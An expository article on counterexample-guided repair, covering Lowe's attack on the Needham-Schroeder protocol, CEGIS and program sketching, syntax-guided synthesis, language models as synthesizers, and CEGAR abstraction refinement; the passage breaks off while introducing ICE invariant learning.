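# Counterexample-guided repair of rule sets

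## Rules, counterexamples and the loop between attacker and defender

Counterexample-guided repair is a method for correcting a set of rules by searching for cases in which the rules fail. A defender proposes a rule set, and an attacker looks for a concrete case in which it breaks a stated requirement. Each case the attacker finds limits what the defender may propose next. The two alternate until the attacker finds no more cases. The method comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that programs and hardware are correct. It suits anything that attaches decisions to conditions, such as an access policy, a communication protocol or a regulation.

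### A protocol that stood for seventeen years

In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Needham and Schroeder (1978) published several protocols by which two parties on a network can verify each other's identity. They assumed that an intruder can put a computer on every communication path, copy or alter messages, replay old ones and send false ones. One of their protocols uses public-key encryption, in which each party has a secret key and a public key that anyone may look up. Anyone can encrypt a message with a party's public key, but only that party, using its secret key, can decrypt it.

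The full protocol has seven messages, but four of them only fetch public keys from a server. Parties who already hold each other's keys need three:

1. A → B: {Na, A}, encrypted for B
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}, encrypted for A
3. A → B: {Nb}, encrypted for B

Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers that A and B make up for this one run. A sends Na in a form that only B can read, so when Na comes back, A concludes that B is at the other end. B concludes the same about A when Nb comes back. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham turned this reasoning into a formal proof, in a logic designed for such protocols.

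Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, nevertheless gave a sequence of six messages that defeats the protocol. The attack starts when A opens a session with I, a legitimate but dishonest user of the network.

| Step | Message | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → I: {Na, A}, encrypted for I | A opens an ordinary session with I. |
| 2 | I, posing as A → B: {Na, A}, encrypted for B | I decrypts A's text and encrypts it again for B. |
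| 3 | B → A: {Na, Nb}, encrypted for A | B replies to A. I intercepts the reply and cannot read it. |
| 4 | I → A: {Na, Nb}, encrypted for A | I passes the reply on unread. It has the form that A expects from I. |
| 5 | A → I: {Nb}, encrypted for I | A decrypts the reply and sends Nb to I. |
| 6 | I, posing as A → B: {Nb}, encrypted for B | B concludes that A is at the other end. |

A and B follow the rules at every step, and I gets A to do the decrypting instead of breaking the encryption. The attack can do more damage if the parties use the two nonces as proof of identity later in the session, as some had suggested. Lowe pointed out that if B is a bank, I can then send it an order to transfer £1000 from A's account to I's, with both nonces attached, and the bank will believe the order came from A.

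The protocol seems to be at fault even though A chose to talk to a dishonest party, because the same thing can happen when A talks to an honest party whose secret key has leaked. *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols* (2021) gives this reply to the objection that there is no attack here at all. Still, the objection shows that nobody had written down precisely what the protocol promised to B, or against whom. The 1989 proof went wrong here. Meadows explained in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* that the proof's logic assumes parties do not divulge secrets, whereas in step 2 of the attack I divulges one. *Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols* (2023) also concludes from this case that specifications have to be precise.

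Lowe's repair adds one field. B puts its own name into the second message:

2′. B → A: {Na, Nb, B}, encrypted for A

Step 4 of the attack now fails because A expects a reply containing I's name and finds B's. The reply is encrypted for A, so the attacker, I, can only forward it whole and cannot change the name. The repair does not depend on I being honest about his identity. But in 1995, Lowe could only conjecture that the revised protocol was safe against other attacks.

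### What the renewed check proved

A year later Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, put both versions through FDR, a program that compares a description of a system with a description of what the system may do. FDR builds up the possible sequences of events and returns the shortest forbidden one it can reach. Lowe described A, B and the most general intruder he could think of, one who can intercept anything, decrypt whatever arrives under his own key, replay texts he cannot read and compose new messages from nonces he has learned. He then stated two requirements:

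- A commits to a session with B only if B has taken part in it.
- B commits to a session with A only if A has taken part in it.

FDR confirmed that the 1978 protocol meets the requirement on A's commitments, but found a counterexample to the requirement on B's. The counterexample is a sequence of eight events after which B commits to a session with A, although A has never tried to reach B. The table shows this attack as a series of messages.

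FDR found no attack on the corrected protocol. According to Meadows, each of the two checks took about thirty seconds and covered 251 states. This was a complete search of a very small system with one initiator and one responder, each with a single nonce and so able to take part in only one run. It proves the protocol safe in that system, but leaves open whether an intruder could gather what he needs over several runs, exploit a third honest party, or use someone who plays both roles. More computing time cannot settle this, because the number of runs is unlimited and a model checker of this kind can search only a finite number of them.

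Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a network of any size implies an attack on the small one. Suppose the intruder fools A by posing as B. To do this, he only has to produce message 2, which contains Na. He cannot read the Na that A sent, because it was encrypted for B, so he can only replay the encrypted text to B in another run and learn something from B's answer. That other run requires no further knowledge, so two runs are enough, and FDR had already searched every combination of those two. A similar argument covers the deception of B, and a renaming argument shows that several intruders working together can do no more than one.

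Lowe's result depends on the assumptions that the intruder cannot guess keys, that secret keys stay secret, and that nobody can cut an encrypted text into smaller encrypted texts. He noted that the last assumption can fail under cipher block chaining, a standard way of encrypting long messages. Under such assumptions, the repair has held up well. Meadows checked it with a different tool, the NRL Protocol Analyzer, which searches backwards from an insecure state and sets no limit on the number of runs, and she found no attack. On the original protocol she found additional attacks, in which a party mistakes a nonce for a name. *Automatic Verification of Correspondences for Security Protocols* (2008) uses a simplified version of the corrected protocol as its running example, again with unlimited sessions. *Strands Rocq* (2025) treats both the corrected and the flawed version in a proof assistant,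 a program that checks every step of a proof.

Whether the protocol is secure must be re-examined, however, when the assumptions change. In *Chosen-name Attacks*, Ceelen, Mauw and Radomirović (2008) swapped the two nonces in the second message of the corrected protocol, which makes no difference against an ordinary intruder. The variant became vulnerable when they let the intruder assign names to honest parties, as someone who had taken over the server that hands out network addresses might do. In *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) objected that the earlier proofs all treated encryption as perfect without justifying this cryptographically. They kept an idealized model of encryption but gave a cryptographic implementation of it that is provably secure under active attacks, and on that basis they proved the corrected protocol secure.

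### The vocabulary

A *rule set* is a finite collection of conditions with decisions attached. For example, the three-message protocol has a rule that a participant who receives a text containing their own nonce sends the other nonce back. A *specification* is separate from the rule set and states what a correct rule set must do in every case. Lowe's two requirements on commitments are a specification. They do not specify what to send, and they stayed the same when the protocol changed.

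The *candidate* is the rule set the defender currently proposes, and the *candidate space* is the set of all rule sets the defender can propose. A *counterexample* is a concrete case in which the candidate violates the specification. The formal literature usually calls the defender a synthesizer or a learner, and the attacker an oracle.

However good the attacker is, the defender cannot find a correct answer if its space of candidates doesn't contain one. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues, 2013) proposed a standard form for synthesis problems in which the user supplies a specification and, separately, a grammar that generates the candidates. One of its examples asks for a function f of two integers such that f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x. If the grammar produces only linear expressions of the form ax + by + c, no candidate is correct. Symmetry forces a and b to be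 equal, and setting y to zero then forces both to be 1, because ax + c has to be at least x for both large positive and large negative x. That leaves x + y + c, which is less than x whenever y is less than −c. If the grammar also allows "if … then … else", the same specification is easy to satisfy by returning x if x ≥ y and y otherwise.

An attacker can be a *verifier* or a *falsifier*. A verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it returns none, that proves there are none. A falsifier returns only real counterexamples but may miss some, so failing to find one proves nothing. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) express this distinction as two queries that a defender can make to an attacker. A "correctness query" must return either a yes or a counterexample. A "counterexample query" returns a counterexample if the attacker can find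 one, and otherwise a blank.

The same tool can be a verifier or a falsifier, depending on the question. FDR was a verifier for Lowe's small network, but people cared about whether the protocol was safe on networks of any size, and for that question FDR was only a falsifier. The attack it found was real, but its failure to find one on the corrected version was little evidence that larger networks were safe until Lowe proved by hand that the small-network result extended to them.

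### The problem as a game

In symbols, the defender's task is to establish

∃r ∀x φ(r, x)

which reads: there is a rule set r such that for all cases x, φ(r, x) holds. Here r ranges over the candidate space, x ranges over all possible cases, and φ(r, x) means that r meets the specification on case x. For the protocol, r is the list of messages, and x is everything that can happen on a network running it, including how many parties there are and what the intruder does.

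One can read the formula as a game with two moves. The defender picks r, then the attacker looks at r and picks x. The attacker wins if φ(r, x) is false, and the formula is true if the defender has an r against which no x wins. The order of the moves matters. If the attacker moved first, the defender would only have to find, for each x, some r that copes with it. This is usually worthless and usually easy, because for almost any single attack on a protocol there is a protocol that resists it.

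The obvious method, trying every x against every r, takes too long even for a small access policy. With 20 on–off settings and requests described by 30 yes–no facts, there are about a million policies and a billion requests. That makes about 10¹⁵ pairs, which would take some 36 years to check at a million pairs per second. For protocols, and for functions on whole numbers, the list of cases is infinite.

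The problem is manageable partly because the attacker does not have to try cases one at a time. With r fixed, the attacker needs to determine whether some x makes φ(r, x) false, and general-purpose programs exist for such questions. A SAT solver takes a formula over yes-no variables and either finds values that make it true or reports that there are none. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, arrays and the like. A model checker, such as FDR, explores the states a described system can reach and returns a path to any violation. These problems are intractable in the worst case, but Alur and colleagues note that modern SMT solvers handle instances with thousands of variables.

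The other is that a single counterexample can eliminate many candidates, because it refutes every rule set that fails on the same case, including those that nobody has proposed yet. If each counterexample eliminated half of the remaining policies, 20 of them would reduce the million to one. Lowe needed only one counterexample, out of an infinite number of possible network histories, to arrive at a protocol that survived.

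Sometimes a short list of counterexamples is not enough. Jha and Seshia prove that, for a finite candidate space, the loop cannot in general use fewer counterexamples than the teaching dimension, which learning theory defines as the smallest number of examples with which a teacher can single out any target in a given class. This number can be large. Suppose the correct policy has no exceptions, and the candidate space also contains, for every request, a policy that errs on exactly that request. Each case then eliminates only one wrong policy, so it takes the full list of cases to eliminate them all.

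### The loop

The procedure has four steps:

1. The defender proposes a candidate that meets the specification on every case stored so far. If the candidate space holds no such candidate, the loop ends in failure.
2. The attacker searches for a case in which the candidate violates the specification.
3. If the attacker finds none, the loop stops. After a verifier's search the candidate is correct; after a falsifier's search it has merely survived.
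4. If the attacker finds one, the defender stores the case and returns to step 1.

A *round* consists of one search and the revision made in response to it. Versions of the loop differ in who searches, how the defender revises the candidate, and what the defender keeps from earlier rounds.

The searcher was a model checker in Lowe's case. It can also be a solver, a test program, a suspicious human reader, or a learning agent that gets better at attacking over the rounds.

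Revision can be a small change made by hand, like the one field Lowe added after studying the attack. It can also be fully automatic, as in counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), where the defender is typically a solver too. How the defender revises can determine whether the loop reaches a correct answer. Consider the function f again, with conditional expressions allowed. A defender who starts with the constant 0 meets the counterexample x = 1, y = 0, because f must be at least x. The constant 1 handles that case but fails at x = 2, and the constant 2 fails at x = 3. Every proposal agrees with all the stored cases and every counterexample is real, but a defender who continues this way never finishes, even though "return the larger of the two" was available from the start.

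In step 4, the defender keeps every counterexample. Real defenders may have room for only some of them, which is why Jha and Seshia analyse learners with finite memory separately. A defender who keeps only the latest counterexample can respond to it by returning to a candidate that an earlier counterexample had already refuted.

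## Synthesis from counterexamples

A defender who stores every counterexample still has to find a candidate that fits them all. Lowe had only one attack and worked out the repair by hand. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, uses a solver to find the candidate. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues introduced it in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006) for programmers who know the general form of a fast program but would rather not work out its details. They called their search "counterexample-driven". Solar-Lezama later used the name CEGIS in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*. "Inductive" means that the defender generalizes from examples.

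### Programs with holes

The programmer writes a specification and a sketch. The specification is a slow but obviously correct program. The sketch is a program in which ?? marks each constant that the programmer leaves open.

One of the 2006 examples is to find the rightmost 0 in a machine word and return a word with a single 1 in that position, so that 1010 0111 gives 0000 1000. The specification is a loop that goes through the bits from the right and stops at the first 0. The sketch is one line:

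`~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`

Here ~ flips every bit, and & keeps a 1 only where both words have one. The synthesizer fills the holes with 0 and 1, which gives `~x & (x + 1)`. This works because adding 1 turns the 1s at the right end into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1. The programmer only has to remember that the trick involves adding something, flipping and combining. If the specification is for the rightmost 1 instead, the same sketch works with the constants −1 and 0.

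A hole can stand for a choice between statements as well as for a number. In "if ?? then do this, else do that", the value of the hole decides which statement ends up in the program. Solar-Lezama uses this to swap two words without a third storage place. The sketch has three steps that each assign the same combination of x and y to either x or y, and the solver picks the right sequence. In the same way, a hole can decide whether a condition appears in a rule.

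The method of 2006 applies to finite programs, which take inputs of bounded size and stop after a bounded number of operations. Such a program is a function from input bits to output bits, so a compiler can turn it into a Boolean formula. Let P(x) be the output of the specification on input x, and S(x, c) the output of the sketch when the bits c fill its holes. The task is to establish

∃c ∀x P(x) = S(x, c)

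This is the game between defender and attacker again, with c as the defender's move. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes it as a game between an angelic player, who fills the holes, and a demonic player, who picks the inputs. A SAT solver cannot take the formula directly because it cannot handle "for all x".

### What each solver receives

Solar-Lezama and colleagues therefore divide the formula between two SAT solvers. The synthesizing solver looks for c and the verifying solver looks for x:

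```
I ← { a random input }
repeat
    c ← values for the holes such that P(x) = S(x, c) for every x in I
    if there are none: stop, the sketch cannot be completed
    x ← an input such that P(x) ≠ S(x, c)
    if there is none: stop and return c
    add x to I
```

At round i the store holds the inputs x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁. The synthesizing solver receives

P(x₀) = S(x₀, c) ∧ … ∧ P(xᵢ₋₁) = S(xᵢ₋₁, c)

in which only c is unknown. If it returns the values cᵢ, the verifying solver receives

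P(x) ≠ S(x, cᵢ)

in which only x is unknown. Neither formula contains "for all", and an ordinary SAT solver can handle both.

Every counterexample lengthens the synthesizing solver's formula and rules out some of the remaining candidates. Each stored input is a known constant, so the compiler can simplify its part of the formula before passing it to the solver. This slows the formula's growth and reduces the whole specification to a list of required outputs. Solar-Lezama and colleagues conclude that programmers should not rewrite their specifications to suit the solver.

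### The original benchmarks

The table gives some of the 2006 results. All but the last come from a 1.3 GHz Pentium 3. In a run of n rounds, the verifying solver finds n − 1 counterexamples, because the first input is random and the last search finds none.

| Task | Input bits | Bits to fill in | Rounds | Synthesizing (s) | Verifying (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing factor of a polynomial | 15 | 90 | 4 | 0.85 | 97.93 |
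| Parity of a word | 32 | 45 | 24 | 52.00 | 3.12 |
| Counting the 1s in a word | 16 | 173 | 21 | 1,016.93 | 2.27 |
| Logarithm of a number | 24 | 429 | 52 | 1,006.93 | 2.72 |
| Reversing a word | 64 | 522 | 59 | 90.88 | 8.15 |
| Error-detection code, largest version | 32 | 8,192 | 511 | 223.52 | 589.04 |
| One round of the AES cipher | 256 | 32,768 | 655 | 791 | 3,942 |

A 64-bit word has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, but 58 counterexamples were enough to find a program that reverses all of them. The number of rounds grows with the number of bits to fill in and hardly depends on the number of possible inputs.

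Run time does not depend only on the number of rounds. The polynomial took 4 rounds and 99 seconds, while the parity program took 24 rounds and 55 seconds. In a separate experiment on counting 1s, the solvers took 31 rounds and 1,594 seconds without a hint. The programmers then added the hint that the shift amount starts at one and that each step multiplies it by some number. This made the candidate space smaller and each round easier, which cut the time to 22 seconds, but the solvers still took 29 rounds.

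AES is the standard cipher for encrypting data, and its fast implementations rely on large tables of precomputed numbers. A programmer normally needs some algebra to generate them. Here the solver had to find all 1,024 32-bit entries, and because each input uses only 16 of them, it needed 655 rounds and about 79 minutes. The finished program performed 50,000 encryptions in 21.3 milliseconds, compared with 19.7 milliseconds for the hand-tuned version in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and almost 20 seconds for the specification.

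Solar-Lezama later hypothesized that these counts are low because, for most sketches, a small set of inputs covers the common case and all the corner cases, and only a correct program handles every one of them. He tested 30 problems and plotted the number of rounds against the logarithm of the number of distinct candidates. The fitted line rises by one round for about every 15 bits, so each additional round corresponds to a candidate space about 40,000 times larger. The fit explains about two thirds of the variation. The one clear exception was a program that adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table. Each input gives information about only one table entry, so the loop needed practically all the inputs.

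These results cover small, bounded problems. For most of the programs on whole numbers in the 2012 tests, the verifying solver checked only inputs from 0 to 8. The programs turned out to be right for larger numbers too, but Solar-Lezama found this out by reading them. The solver could falsify a program but not prove it right for all numbers, which is what a user would actually want to know.

### Twenty-seven blocking rules

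The same loop can find an access rule. Suppose every request comes from a guest or from staff, concerns confidential or public data, and arrives by day or by night, which makes eight possible requests. A blocking rule is a conjunction that, for each of these three attributes, requires one value, requires the other, or ignores the attribute. The sketch therefore has three holes with three possible values each, which gives 3³ = 27 candidates. A rule that ignores all three attributes blocks every request.

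The specification requires the system to block guest requests for confidential data, at any hour, and to allow all other requests. This run starts with an empty store instead of a random input, so the defender can make any first proposal.

| Round | Candidate: block if | Counterexample | Correct decision | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (always) | staff, public, day | allow | 19 |
| 2 | guest | guest, public, day | allow | 15 |
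| 3 | confidential | staff, confidential, day | allow | 11 |
| 4 | night | guest, confidential, day | block | 2 |
| 5 | guest and confidential and day | guest, confidential, night | block | 1 |
| 6 | guest and confidential | none | | 1 |

An "allow" counterexample removes every rule that blocks the request. A rule blocks a request if, for each attribute, it either ignores the attribute or requires the value that the request has. That leaves two options for each of three attributes, so eight of the 27 rules block any given request. A "block" counterexample removes the other 19. Some of these rules have usually gone already, and the actual removals are as follows:

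1. *Staff, public, day: allow* removes eight rules: "always", "staff", "public", "day", "staff and public", "staff and day", "public and day", and "staff and public and day".
2. *Guest, public, day: allow* removes four more: "guest", "guest and public", "guest and day", and "guest and public and day".
3. *Staff, confidential, day: allow* also removes four: "confidential", "staff and confidential", "confidential and day", and "staff and confidential and day".
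4. *Guest, confidential, day: block* removes all nine rules that require night: "night" alone, "night" with any one of guest, staff, confidential and public, and "night" with any of the four pairs of these, such as guest and public.
5. *Guest, confidential, night: block* removes "guest and confidential and day".

In round 5 the synthesizing solver has to find a rule that allows the first three requests and blocks the fourth. Two rules do so, and nothing makes the solver choose the shorter one. It happens to pick the longer one, which mentions the day, and this adds one more round.

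The number of rules eliminated in a round also depends on which counterexample the attacker returns. The rule "night" in round 4 also wrongly stops staff from reading public data at night. If the attacker had returned that request, it would have eliminated only four rules and left seven. Both counterexamples are valid, and a verifier may return either.

Although only one rule is left after round 5, the search in round 6 is needed because the correct rule might not be among the 27 candidates. Suppose the specification also blocked staff from confidential data at night. All five counterexamples would carry the same decisions as before, so the defender would still arrive at "guest and confidential". The sixth search would then return a staff request for confidential data at night, which the system should block. No candidate fits all six cases, so the loop would correctly report that no single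 conjunction meets the specification.

### Searching a grammar

A sketch fixes the shape of the program in advance, whereas the grammar in syntax-guided synthesis may allow expressions of any size. Alur and colleagues proposed a form for these problems that consists of a specification, a grammar and a background theory, such as integer arithmetic, which fixes what the symbols mean. They compared three kinds of defender on such problems, all inside the same CEGIS loop.

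The enumerative defender goes through the expressions from small to large and sends the verifier only those that fit every stored input. Asked for the larger of two numbers, it proceeded like this:

| Candidate | Fails on (x, y) | Result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| y | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| x + y | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y, else x | no input | | |

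The defender tried about 200 expressions and sent only five to the verifier. The stored inputs also keep the search small. If two expressions give the same results on all of them, the defender uses only one to build larger expressions. After two counterexamples, for instance, it treats 1 and x + y as equivalent because both give 1 each time. The third counterexample separates them. Because any new counterexample can do this, the enumeration has to restart whenever one is added.

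The symbolic defender encodes the choice of expression as a formula and gives it to an SMT solver, much as Solar-Lezama and colleagues did with a SAT solver. The stochastic defender starts from a random expression and repeatedly changes random parts of it. It always accepts a change if the new expression does at least as well on the stored inputs. If the new expression fails on k more of them, it accepts the change with probability e^(−k/2), which is about 61% for k = 1. Accepting some worse expressions lets the search escape local optima.

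The enumerative defender beat the stochastic one on all but two benchmarks. The symbolic one came last and failed to finish 29 of 57 bit-manipulation problems. Alur and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these results, since the tools were prototypes and the benchmarks few. Sketch, the tool that grew out of the 2006 work, is also symbolic but more carefully tuned, and it failed to finish only 11. The benchmarks also favoured enumeration, because none of the bit-manipulation problems required the defender to find an unusual constant.

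### Counterexamples that rule out a whole shape

Unusual constants are hard for plain CEGIS. *Counterexample Guided Inductive Synthesis Modulo Theories* (Abate, David and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a function that must be negative for x below 334,455 and zero otherwise. Suppose the defender already knows the answer has the form "if x < ? then −1, else 0". It tries 0 as the threshold and gets the counterexample x = 0. It tries 1 and gets x = 1. Each counterexample removes one threshold, so the loop can try 334,455 wrong thresholds before it reaches the right one.

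A related problem had arisen in Sketch with concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once. A counterexample for such a program records one run, and taken literally it may rule out only the candidate that produced it. Solar-Lezama explains that the synthesizer therefore extracts the order of events that led to the failure and requires later candidates to either work correctly under that order or prevent it.

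Abate and colleagues generalize differently, using a method called CEGIS(T) that adds a solver for a theory T, such as linear arithmetic. When a candidate fails, the method removes its constants and keeps the remaining shape, which they call a skeleton. The theory solver then looks for constants that make the skeleton correct on every input. If such constants exist, the search ends; otherwise, the method excludes every program with that skeleton.

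In the example, the first candidate is the constant function 0. Its skeleton is a single unknown v₁, which would have to be both negative and zero, so the defender excludes all constant functions at once. The next candidate is "if x < 100 then −3, else 1", with the skeleton "if x < v₁ then v₂, else v₃". The theory solver works out what the three constants must satisfy:

- v₂ < 0 and v₃ = 0, because the function has to be negative for small x and zero for large x.
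- v₁ ≥ 334455, because otherwise some x below 334455 would get the value 0.
- v₁ ≤ 334455, because otherwise some x from 334455 upwards would get a negative value.

It returns 334455, −1 and 0, and the search ends in its second round. The shape was right, but −3 and 100 were both far from the correct values.

The theory solver can be Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which eliminates x from a set of linear inequalities, or an SMT solver that accepts formulas containing "for all". The paper compares both versions with plain CEGIS and with CVC4, a leading solver, on 80 problems with a ten-minute limit for each. In 48 of these, the task was to find invariants, which are conditions that hold throughout a program's run and help to prove it safe.

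| Tool | Invariants solved (of 48) | Others solved (of 32) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEGIS(T) with an SMT solver | 33 | 23 | 56 |
| CEGIS(T) with elimination | 16 | 17 | 33 |
| Plain CEGIS | 16 | 19 | 35 |
| CVC4 | 6 | 24 | 30 |

Generalizing helped on problems whose answers needed constants, but only with the SMT solver. CVC4 did slightly better on the other problems and was much faster on the ones it solved, averaging 1.3 seconds against 34.1. Abate and colleagues ran all the tools without grammars, and chose CVC4 for comparison partly because it does well without them. They add that, as far as they know, nobody had used it this way on functions of machine words, so its developers may not have fully tested it for that use.

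### Other questions a defender can ask

So far the defender has proposed a candidate and received a failing case. Jha and Seshia treat this exchange as one form of oracle-guided inductive synthesis, in which the defender queries an oracle that has access to the specification. The forms differ in which queries the oracle can answer.

| Query | What the defender asks | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Is this example right or wrong? | The label |
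| Witness | Give me a right (or a wrong) example. | An example, if there is one |
| Counterexample | Can you find a case against this candidate? | A case, or a blank |
| Correctness | Is this candidate correct? | Yes, or no with a case |
| Crafted correctness | Does this other candidate meet this other specification, which I made up? | Yes, or no with a case |
| Distinguishing input | Does a different candidate fit the same examples? | That candidate and a case on which the two differ, or no |

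CEGIS uses witness and counterexample queries. The 2006 algorithm starts with a random input, which is the answer to a witness query. When the attacker is a verifier, a correctness query can replace the counterexample query. Dana Angluin's much older L* algorithm uses membership and correctness queries to learn finite automata, which are simple machines that accept some strings and reject others.

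The distinguishing-input query helps when checking a whole candidate is expensive or impossible. Suppose nobody can verify a whole blocking rule, but a security officer can judge any single request. In the example above, after four counterexamples, the defender has the rule "guest and confidential and day" and asks whether another rule also fits. The query returns "guest and confidential" and a night-time request on which the two rules disagree. A membership query to the officer about that request shows which rule is wrong. A further distinguishing query finds no other rule, so the defender can stop.

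It would also stop there under the stricter policy that keeps staff away from confidential data at night, but its answer would be wrong. Distinguishing queries only compare the candidates with one another, so they cannot reveal that all of them are wrong. The method therefore makes a correctness query once a single candidate is left. Jha and Seshia mention the analysis of disguised malware as an application, where it helps to need very few correctness queries because each one takes a lot of work.

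### Synthesis tools in 2025 and 2026

The loop is now a standard component. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025), which synthesizes formulas for showing what an image classifier responds to, says that oracle-guided synthesis is the most common approach to syntax-guided problems and that enumerative defenders are the most common kind of defender. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) uses an existing syntax-guided solver as a subroutine to construct systems that respond continually to their surroundings. It adds that counterexample-guided tools try small candidates first and so tend to return the simplest solution.

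The larger change is that the defender may now be a language model. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) describes a loop in which the model writes a program, which an SMT solver, static analyzer, compiler or test suite then checks. If the check fails, the failing case goes into the next prompt and the model tries again. The paper, a review, describes this approach as highly effective for program repair and formal synthesis.

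The 2006 loop loses some of its guarantees when a language model replaces the SAT solver. A SAT solver's candidate fits every stored input by construction, but a language model can have a counterexample in its prompt and still write a program that fails on it, so the loop has to rerun the stored cases on each new candidate. When a SAT solver finds no candidate, none exists, but a language model's failure to find one doesn't prove that. If the checker is a test suite, it can only falsify programs, so one that passes may still be wrong.

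A strict final check restores the guarantee for the programs that pass it. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) compares language models with cvc5, the successor of CVC4, on the same syntax-guided problems. A program first checks whether the answer obeys the grammar, and the SMT solver Z3 then checks it against the specification on all inputs.

*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) had language models infer regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings) and found that counterexamples from a verifier substantially improved the results. Clustered counterexamples worked best, perhaps because a group of related failures shows the fault more clearly than a single failure does. CEGIS(T) is based on the same idea.

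A language model can also guide a conventional search instead of writing the candidates to be checked. *Narcissus* (2026) enumerates programs from a grammar and uses a language model's proposals to decide which to try first. Its specification is a fixed list of inputs with their outputs, and the search stops at the first program that reproduces them. Checking a program against this list takes little compute, but no attacker adds cases that the list lacks. Given only the first four requests in the access example, such a search could stop at "guest and confidential and day" and leave confidential data open to guests at night.

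## Loops that revise the model, the proof or the assumptions

In CEGIS, each counterexample narrows the choice of programs. Four related methods instead use counterexamples to revise a simplified model of a system, a proof about a program, the assumptions behind a set of requirements, or a player's list of known moves. In these loops, a counterexample can be false, or it can be real but not show what needs to change.

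### Models that are too coarse

FDR searched only 251 states to check Lowe's small network, but every component added to a system multiplies the number of states. A chip with 500 latches, each storing one bit, has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible states, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Engineers therefore check a simplified model, which they used to build by hand. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this work in their 2000 paper *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, with a method now known as CEGAR.

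The method sorts the states into groups and treats each group as one state of an abstract model. The abstract model has a step from group G to group H whenever some state in G has a step to some state in H. Every run of the real system has a counterpart in the abstract model, so if the abstract model cannot reach a forbidden state, the real system can't either. The abstract model may reach a forbidden state even when the real system cannot, because an abstract path can enter a group at one state and leave it from another. A path that violates the specification in the abstract model but corresponds to no real run is called a *spurious counterexample*.

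A check of the abstract model thus has the opposite weakness to a falsifier's. If it finds no violation, that proves the system has none, but a violation it does find may not occur in the real system. The journal version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), calls this kind of abstraction over-approximation. Under-approximation instead removes behaviour from the system, so any violation found is real, but finding none proves nothing.

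Consider a public terminal with six screens:

| Screen | Leads to |
|---|---|
| Start | guest menu |
| Guest menu | help menu, public file |
| Help menu | guest menu |
| Public file | guest menu |
| Admin menu | confidential file |
| Confidential file | admin menu |

The specification requires that nobody who begins at the start screen ever reaches the confidential file. Suppose the abstract model merges the three menus into one group, "menu", and keeps the other screens apart. The loop then runs as follows:

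1. *Check.* The model checker returns the path start → menu → confidential file.
2. *Replay.* From the start screen the real terminal can only go to the guest menu, and the guest menu does not lead to the confidential file. The path is spurious.
3. *Split.* The replay got stuck in "menu". The method has to separate the guest menu, which the replay reached, from the admin menu, which has the step to the confidential file.
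4. *Check again*, with the new groups.

The help menu can go into either group. If it joins the guest menu, the second check finds no path and the proof is complete with five groups. If it joins the admin menu, the checker returns start → guest menu → help or admin menu → confidential file. This path is also spurious, so the method has to split again. It ends with six groups, one for each screen, so the abstraction is no smaller than the original model.

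Clarke and colleagues' program would make the worse choice here, because it always groups leftover states with those that have the offending step. They accepted this for speed. In a real design, a state combines the values of many variables, and they prove that finding the split with the fewest groups is NP-hard, which means no efficient method for it is known. When there are no leftover states, a fast algorithm finds the best split.

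Some counterexamples are loops. A traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red always returns to red. If green and yellow form one group, "go", the abstract model has a step from "go" to itself and can stay there forever. The group has only two states, so a real run that stayed in it for three steps would repeat a state and could then do so forever. The real light leaves after two steps, so the loop is spurious. Clarke and colleagues prove that the size of the smallest group in a loop limits how many times the replay must go round it.

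The method first groups states using the conditions in the program text, putting two states together if they satisfy the same conditions. In one example, x and y each range over 0, 1 and 2, and the conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine pairs form five groups. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), for instance, go together because both satisfy only x = y.

The largest test was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu, with about 500 latches and 10,000 lines of code in SMV, the model checker's input language. Two leading model checkers could not handle the design. The new program abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, refined the model three times and found a previously unknown bug. Fujitsu's engineers had already cut the original 61,500 lines of hardware code to 10,600 by hand, so the process was not fully automatic.

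Clarke and colleagues compared their program with a standard model checker that first discards variables irrelevant to the requirement, using five smaller designs. Their program was faster on all five, but on three of them both programs took 35 seconds or less. The clearest gain was on the design of a PCI bus, which connects the parts of a computer. The standard checker took 2,343 seconds on it, and their program took 546.

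### Invariants and implication counterexamples

CEGAR can tell whether a counterexample is false by replaying it. When the aim is to find an invariant for a loop in a program, a counterexample can be perfectly real and still leave open what is wrong with the proposal. Garg, Löding and colleagues, in *ICE* (2014), divide this search between a learner and a teacher. The learner proposes a condition H on the program's variables without ever seeing the program, which keeps its task simple even when the program uses complicated data structures. The teacher knows the program and puts H through three tests:

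- *Start.* Every state in which the loop can begin satisfies H.
- *End.* Every state that satisfies H, and in which the loop stops, leads to the required result.
- *Step.* If a state satisfies H and the loop runs once more, the new state satisfies H too.

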